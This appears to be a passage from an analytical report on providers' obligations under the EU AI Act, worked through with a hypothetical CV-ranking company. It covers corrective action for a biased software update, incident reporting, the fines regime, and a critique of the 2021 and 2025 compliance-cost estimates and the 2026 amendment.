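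If the tool learns separately for each employer, 200 customers would have 200 different models after a year, and their average results could hide a bad one. The Act does not specify whether these are one system or many. Testing every model against the same limits is the safest approach, though some employers will have too few applicants for a reliable test.

### A fault found after release

Suppose that in January 2028 the company updates the software that extracts text from CVs. In March an employer complains about odd rankings. An engineer finds that the new version often treats parental leave as the end of someone's last job, and that women's scores have dropped.

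Article 20 applies as soon as the company has "reason to consider" that the tool does not conform, so it cannot wait for proof. It must immediately correct the tool, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. For software, the right measure depends on where the faulty version is:

| Faulty version | What the company does | In the Act's terms |
|---|---|---|
| On the company's servers | Switches off the ranking and restores the earlier version | Disabling, then bringing into conformity |
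| On employers' servers | Sends a patch, and has employers who cannot install it stop using the tool | Bringing into conformity, or recall |
| With a reseller, not yet sold | Stops the reseller from supplying it | Withdrawal |

The company must inform its distributors and, where applicable, the employers, the importers and its authorised representative. Discrimination is also a risk to fundamental rights, so the company must investigate the causes with the employer who complained and inform the market surveillance authority. A provider with a certificate would also have to inform its notified body.

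Article 20 does not require anyone to tell the rejected applicants about the fault. It also does not expressly require the company to rerun the rankings from January to March, although a patch does not help the people already rejected. The company should be able to identify the affected vacancies from the logs, and it should send each employer that list.

If the authority finds out first, it can evaluate the tool under Article 79 and order corrective action, normally within 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can ban the tool from the national market or have it recalled. It can do the same if the company does not correct a missing CE marking, declaration or registration when told to. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

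### What an authority can ask for

Under point (k) and Article 21, if a competent authority makes a request and gives its reasons, the company must provide all the information and documentation needed to show that the tool meets the Section 2 requirements. The member state decides which official EU language the company must use. If a Belgian authority wanted to know whether the tool disadvantages older applicants, the company would send the relevant parts of the technical documentation, its bias tests and the logs under its control. The authority would have to ask the employer for any logs on the employer's servers. If the company had never tested for age bias, it could hand over everything it has and still fail to demonstrate conformity.

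Although point (k) mentions only Section 2, other articles give authorities access to more of the provider's records. Article 18 makes the quality management documents available to them. Under Article 74, a market surveillance authority can also get full access to the training and test data where its task requires it. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and if testing and the provider's documents have proved insufficient. Officials must keep what they receive confidential.

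A rejected applicant cannot make a request under point (k), but can complain to the market surveillance authority. A national equality body can obtain documents through that authority and, if the documents are insufficient, ask it to organise a test of the tool.

### Two duties missing from the list

Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Article 16 does not mention either article, but Article 17 requires the quality management system to cover both duties.

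Under Article 72, the company must actively collect and analyse data on how the tool performs throughout its life, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The company could, for example, ask employers to have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs each quarter and report how many they would have shortlisted. The Commission was originally supposed to impose a binding template for the plan, but the 2026 amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template. These are due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the company's duties begin.

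Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it occurred. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The relevant kind for the CV-ranking company is a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination in hiring. The company must report as soon as it has established that the tool caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

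In some cases the reporting period starts when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the company's contracts should require employers to pass on problems within a day or so. It may be unclear for months whether the parental-leave fault led to unlawful discrimination, but Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and the company should submit one.

The fault also creates a conflict between acting quickly and preserving evidence. Article 20 requires the company to correct the fault immediately, but under Article 73 it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. The company can meet both requirements on the same day by saving a copy of the faulty version with its logs, informing the authorities and then installing the fix.

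### What a breach can cost

The omission of Articles 72 and 73 from Article 16 matters for fines. Article 99(4) lists the provisions whose breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list includes providers' obligations under Article 16 but does not mention Article 72 or 73.

A failure to monitor the tool probably still counts as a breach of Article 16. Point (c) requires a quality management system that complies with Article 17, which requires "the setting-up, implementation and maintenance" of post-market monitoring. A plan that nobody carries out does not meet that wording. For incidents, Article 17 requires only "procedures related to the reporting". A company with sound procedures that misses one deadline could argue that it breached only Article 73. An authority might answer that the company also failed to report the risk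 under Article 20, which Article 16(j) covers. That argument works if the company told the authority nothing, but is weaker if the company reported the fault and only filed the formal incident report late.

Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request carries a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For SMEs, the limit is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, except for prohibited AI practices. With invented turnovers, the maximum fines are:

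| Provider | Annual turnover | Breach of Article 16 | Misleading an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CV-ranking company, an SME | €8 million | €240,000 | €80,000 |
| A small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| A large company | €2 billion | €60 million | €20 million |

Without the amendment, the small mid-cap would have faced maximum fines of €15 million and €7.5 million. The actual amounts may be far lower, since authorities must consider factors such as the harm done, negligence, cooperation and whether the company reported the breach itself. For a firm with one product, a sales ban could easily cost more than the fine.

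Member states can fill the gap in penalties for breaches of Articles 72 and 73. Article 99(1) requires them to lay down penalties and other enforcement measures, including warnings and non-monetary measures, for any infringement of the Act by providers and other operators. The penalty for a late incident report may therefore differ from one country to another.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, does not have this problem. With some exceptions, it has sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and for those integrated into very large online platforms. Under the new Article 75c, it can fine their providers up to the Article 99(4) maximum for infringing any applicable provision, "including those not listed". It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each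 day that a provider fails to comply with certain orders. If the maker of a large language model sold its own CV-ranking tool and reported an incident late, it would clearly risk a fine of up to 3% of turnover. A national authority would supervise the 60-person company, which uses a model licensed from that maker, and the company's penalty for the same delay would depend largely on national law.

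## What compliance costs and whether the burden is justified

Estimates of the cost of the high-risk duties range from about €10,000 to €400,000, largely because they count different things. An estimate may cover one system or a whole company, and a one-time or yearly cost. It may include everything a company spends on testing, for example, or only the spending the Act adds. A company that would have tested its CV rankings anyway has no added cost for that test.

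Nobody has measured the actual cost of these duties, because they do not apply until December 2027. The main figures are forecasts from 2021, when the law was still a draft.

### The forecasts of 2021

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the costs for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They calculated how much staff time each new activity would take, and what that time would cost, under five requirements: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. According to DataGuidance's summary, the total was about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it.

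That figure is for a company that meets none of the requirements beforehand. For companies that follow standard business procedures, the Commission's impact assessment gave a theoretical maximum of around €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeated these figures four years later.

All of these estimates omit the most expensive item, a new quality management system, which Renda and colleagues estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) says Commission staff left it out because most companies making AI systems supposedly have one already. That assumption is reasonable for a medical device maker, since product law already requires one, but much less so for a 60-person company that has only sold HR software.

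The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, used the same study to forecast that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), written by members of the study team, replied that the Center had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, whereas the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting this reduces €30 billion to €3 billion, before any allowance for what companies already do. The paper also pointed out that the Center had treated whole sectors as high-risk, although in education, for example, the draft covered only certain uses, such as assessing students.

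For a small business with one product and no quality management system, the Center put the cost at up to €400,000. CEPS suspected that the Center had added a one-off cost of €330,000 to a yearly cost of €71,400. A year later Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, gave "at least €400,000" as the one-off cost, so what looks like the top of the range had become the minimum. But the Center was right to count the quality management system, which accounts for most of the cost for a company that has to build one.

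Voss argued more convincingly that the Commission's wage rate of €32 an hour was too low for AI developers and compliance specialists. In 2025, the Commission itself used €40 an hour to estimate the labour cost of registering a system. At that rate, a labour-only estimate of €10,000 rises to €12,500, and at €80 an hour it rises to €25,000.

Press coverage gives another range, €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes it to the Commission but names no document, and the figures the Commission restated in 2025 are lower. Mills also applies the range to systems already subject to product-safety and quality management rules, which would exclude the CV-ranking tool. The company should not budget with this range until someone identifies its source.

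### What the CV-ranking company might pay

The table applies the 2021 figures to the company. It treats the €10,000 and the €30,000 as yearly costs and starts maintenance of the quality management system in the second year. It leaves out the cost of verification by an outside body, because the company assesses its own tool.

| Starting point | First year | Each later year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
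| Standard procedures and a quality management system | €10,000 | €10,000 | €50,000 |
| Standard procedures, no quality management system | €203,000 to €340,000 | €81,400 | €528,600 to €665,600 |
| Neither | €223,000 to €360,000 | €101,400 | €628,600 to €765,600 |

In the second row, for example, the company pays €10,000 plus €193,000 to €330,000 in the first year, and €10,000 plus €71,400 in each later year. For a company with a turnover of €8 million, that is 2.5% to 4.3% of turnover in the first year and about 1% in each later year. In the first row, the cost is about 0.1% of turnover.

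The company probably falls between the first two rows, since it already does much of the engineering part of quality management. A second high-risk product would add only about €10,000 a year, because the same quality management system would cover both.

### The figures from 2025

The European Commission acknowledged in its 2025 staff document that there were still no reliable calculations of compliance costs. It had received 44 replies to a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to follow parts of the Act early. It asked them how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards. Of those who answered, 20% expected an increase of at least 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The others gave no figure. The Commission estimated an average increase of 34%.

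This average is fragile. It comes out at exactly 34% if one uses 80%, 65% and 35% for the three groups and counts respondents who gave no figure as zero. Excluding those respondents would give 57%. The unrounded percentages are also possible only if there were 15 or 30 respondents, so the group expecting the largest increase may be three companies.

The 34% then went into the Commission's forecast of what its proposed amendment would save each year:

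| Proposed change | Forecast saving | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| No duty on companies to ensure AI literacy among staff | €222.75 million | Parliament and the Council kept a softer duty |
| Postponing the high-risk rules | €68 million to €204 million | Adopted, with fixed dates |
| More supervision by the AI Office | €3.7 million, for public authorities | Adopted with changes |
| Simpler documentation for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | Adopted |
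| No registration of systems judged not to be high-risk | €148,500 | Rejected in favour of a shorter form |

Between half and three quarters of the total of €297.2 million to €433.2 million therefore came from AI literacy, which Article 16 does not cover. The figure for small mid-caps also seems wrong. The Commission started with 38,000 such companies and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the Act's requirements affect 10% of the developers. That gives about 520 companies, but the Commission used 1,250, which is roughly the result without the 41% step. With 520 companies at €2,000 each, the saving would be about €1 million.

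The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and criticises the lack of a comprehensive impact assessment. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) justifies this omission by saying that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. That is hard to accept for the postponement, because the Commission proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards and the legislators chose fixed dates instead.

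### The case against the burden

Critics argue that fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. Maintaining a quality management system for €71,400 a year takes about 1,800 hours at €40 an hour, or most of one full-time job. A company of 60 can absorb that, but it is a large part of the payroll for a start-up of six. The usual reply is that a biased ranking harms an applicant just as much when it comes from a small company. This justifies holding a small company's tool to the same requirements, but it does not show that the company needs as much paperwork to meet them.

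The Act simplifies some paperwork for smaller companies. SMEs (in general, companies with fewer than 250 staff) could already simplify their technical documentation. Small mid-caps (fewer than 750) now can too, and notified bodies must accept the simplified form. Article 63 used to let only microenterprises meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, but the European Union extended this to all SMEs in 2026. Small mid-caps do not get this concession, although Article 17(2) now names them among the companies whose size affects what is proportionate.

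The CV-ranking company could lose the benefit of Article 63 because of who owns it. The article excludes SMEs with "partner" or "linked" enterprises, and two firms are generally partners if one holds at least 25% of the other. If another software firm bought 30% of the company, the company could still be an SME and use the simplified documentation, but it would need the full quality management system, scaled to its size. The Commission has to produce the form for simplified documentation and the guidelines on simplified quality management, but neither article sets a deadline.

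A second complaint is that late standards have made compliance more expensive. The legislators accept this. Recital 2 of the 2026 amendment describes the burden as "heavier than expected", and Recital 40 gives the delays in standards, guidance and national authorities as the reason for the postponement. Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what an adequate bias test looks like, and may have to redo the work if an authority disagrees. Standards are voluntary, so a company can comply without them, but it is harder to know when it has done enough.

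The postponement solves this only if the standards arrive in time for companies to use them. EAIF (2025), in a position paper calling for more time for European AI companies, estimated that companies need at least 12 months to implement them. If that is right, the standards for Annex III systems had to be ready by 2 December 2026. Only the standard on quality management was ready by then, so the extra time was already too short for the rest.

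In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark and Ireland supported fixed dates, and Denmark wanted the relevant guidance at least six months before the rules apply. Fixed dates let a company plan its budget, but the company also bears the risk of further delays. The adopted text calls for support "in due time", but its deadline for the guidance on post-market monitoring leaves less time than the six months Denmark wanted.

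The third complaint, that the Act duplicates product law, mainly concerns companies such as a manufacturer of AI-based medical devices, which already has to manage risks, document its product and monitor it after sale. It does not concern the CV-ranking company, whose tool falls under no product law. EAIF warned of duplicate documentation and strained notified bodies. Recital 37 of the amendment, however, states that the Act covers risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complements product law "without duplicating" it. As with quality management, the manufacturer can also add the AI risks to its existing risk management system.

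Recital 42 acknowledges that applying the Act alongside machinery law "might lead to overlaps". Whether requirements are duplicated depends on the product and how well the law governing it deals with AI. In the Commission's panel of small and medium-sized companies, 8% of respondents mentioned bureaucracy or duplication as a difficulty, while 30% mentioned uncertainty about scope and applicable rules. The panel covered small firms in general, so this is weak evidence about medical devices, but it suggests that clearer guidance would help more companies than exemptions would.

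### What regulated products gained

Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. The acts can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for the products concerned, as long as overall protection does not fall. Parliament or the Council can block an act within three months. The power covers only products in Section A of Annex I, so the CV-ranking company cannot benefit.

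The Commission cannot limit Article 16 directly, but it can reduce what the article requires by limiting other articles. If a delegated act limited the logging requirement in Article 12 for a type of medical device, point (a) of Article 16 would presumably no longer require full compliance with it, since otherwise the limitation would have no effect. Providers would still need the conformity assessment, the declaration of conformity and the CE marking, because these rest on Articles 43, 47 and 48. They would also still have to provide their name and address and meet the accessibility requirements.

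The change for machinery is more definite, because its move to Section B of Annex I takes it out of Article 16. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect the Section 2 requirements and the articles on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and incident reporting, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The manufacturer of a robot arm with an AI safety component will deal with one law, but its internal work may be much the same. If the Commission missed the date, neither the new requirements nor the AI Act's own duties would apply in the meantime.

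### The case for the duties

Employers may never notice the suitable applicants whom the CV-ranking tool rejects, so they put little pressure on the company to find these errors. Renda and colleagues described bias and discrimination as perhaps the most widely documented risk AI poses to fundamental rights.

The cost also looks smaller when spread over the people affected. Suppose the company has 200 customers, each of which fills ten vacancies a year with 200 applicants per vacancy, so the tool ranks 400,000 applications a year. A yearly cost of €81,400 is then about 20 cents per application, and even a first-year cost of €340,000 is only 85 cents. That seems a modest price for checking whether the tool treats women or older applicants unfairly, as long as the money pays for such checks and not mainly for forms.

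Supporters of the Act cannot rely too heavily on the low estimates, however. If most providers already do the required work, the duties cost little because they change little. Most of the benefit has to come from providers that do not yet test for bias or keep usable records. These providers also face the higher costs, which may reflect how much of the required work they had not been doing.

Providers can already assess their own systems for most Annex III uses, which keeps the procedure light. Dropping the documentation requirement too would save money, but it would leave an authority investigating a complaint with little to examine.

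The delay also means that applicants wait 16 months longer for the protection, and tools already on the market can stay outside the rules for even longer if their design does not change significantly. In its proposal, the European Commission did not expect the amendment to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights. But its staff document of the same day acknowledged that postponement could delay the benefits for those rights, and judged this proportionate because the rules might otherwise be unworkable or extremely costly.

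That judgement is defensible, since many member states had not designated their authorities on time and unenforced duties protect few people. Discrimination law and the GDPR also still apply, but a rejected applicant needs evidence to rely on them, and the logs and bias tests required by the Act would often be the best available. Firms that prepared for August 2026 have spent money that their slower competitors have not, and in the Commission's consultations, NGOs, especially consumer associations, warned that delay could discourage companies from investing in compliance.

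### Whether the changes are cosmetic

The Italian think tank I-Com (2026) reported that many respondents to the proposal feared for fundamental rights, while others found the simplification too modest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) takes the second view, calling the adopted changes "more cosmetic than real" and arguing that the EU has only given itself more time.

For the CV-ranking company, this is largely right. Every Section 2 requirement still applies to its tool, which still needs a conformity assessment and a registration. The new wording on proportionate quality management adds little, because the 2024 text already tied the effort to the provider's size. Article 63 could bring real savings on the most expensive item, but nobody can calculate them until the Commission publishes its guidelines. The 16-month delay saves the company about €108,500 in the running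 costs shown in the table's second row.

A small mid-cap selling the same kind of software gains more, with simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. Raposo's description does not fit machinery, because manufacturers now fall under a different law. It is too early to tell whether it fits medical devices, lifts and other products in Section A, because Article 2(13) could remove a large part of their manufacturers' duties or almost none, depending on how strictly the Commission interprets "equivalent" protection.
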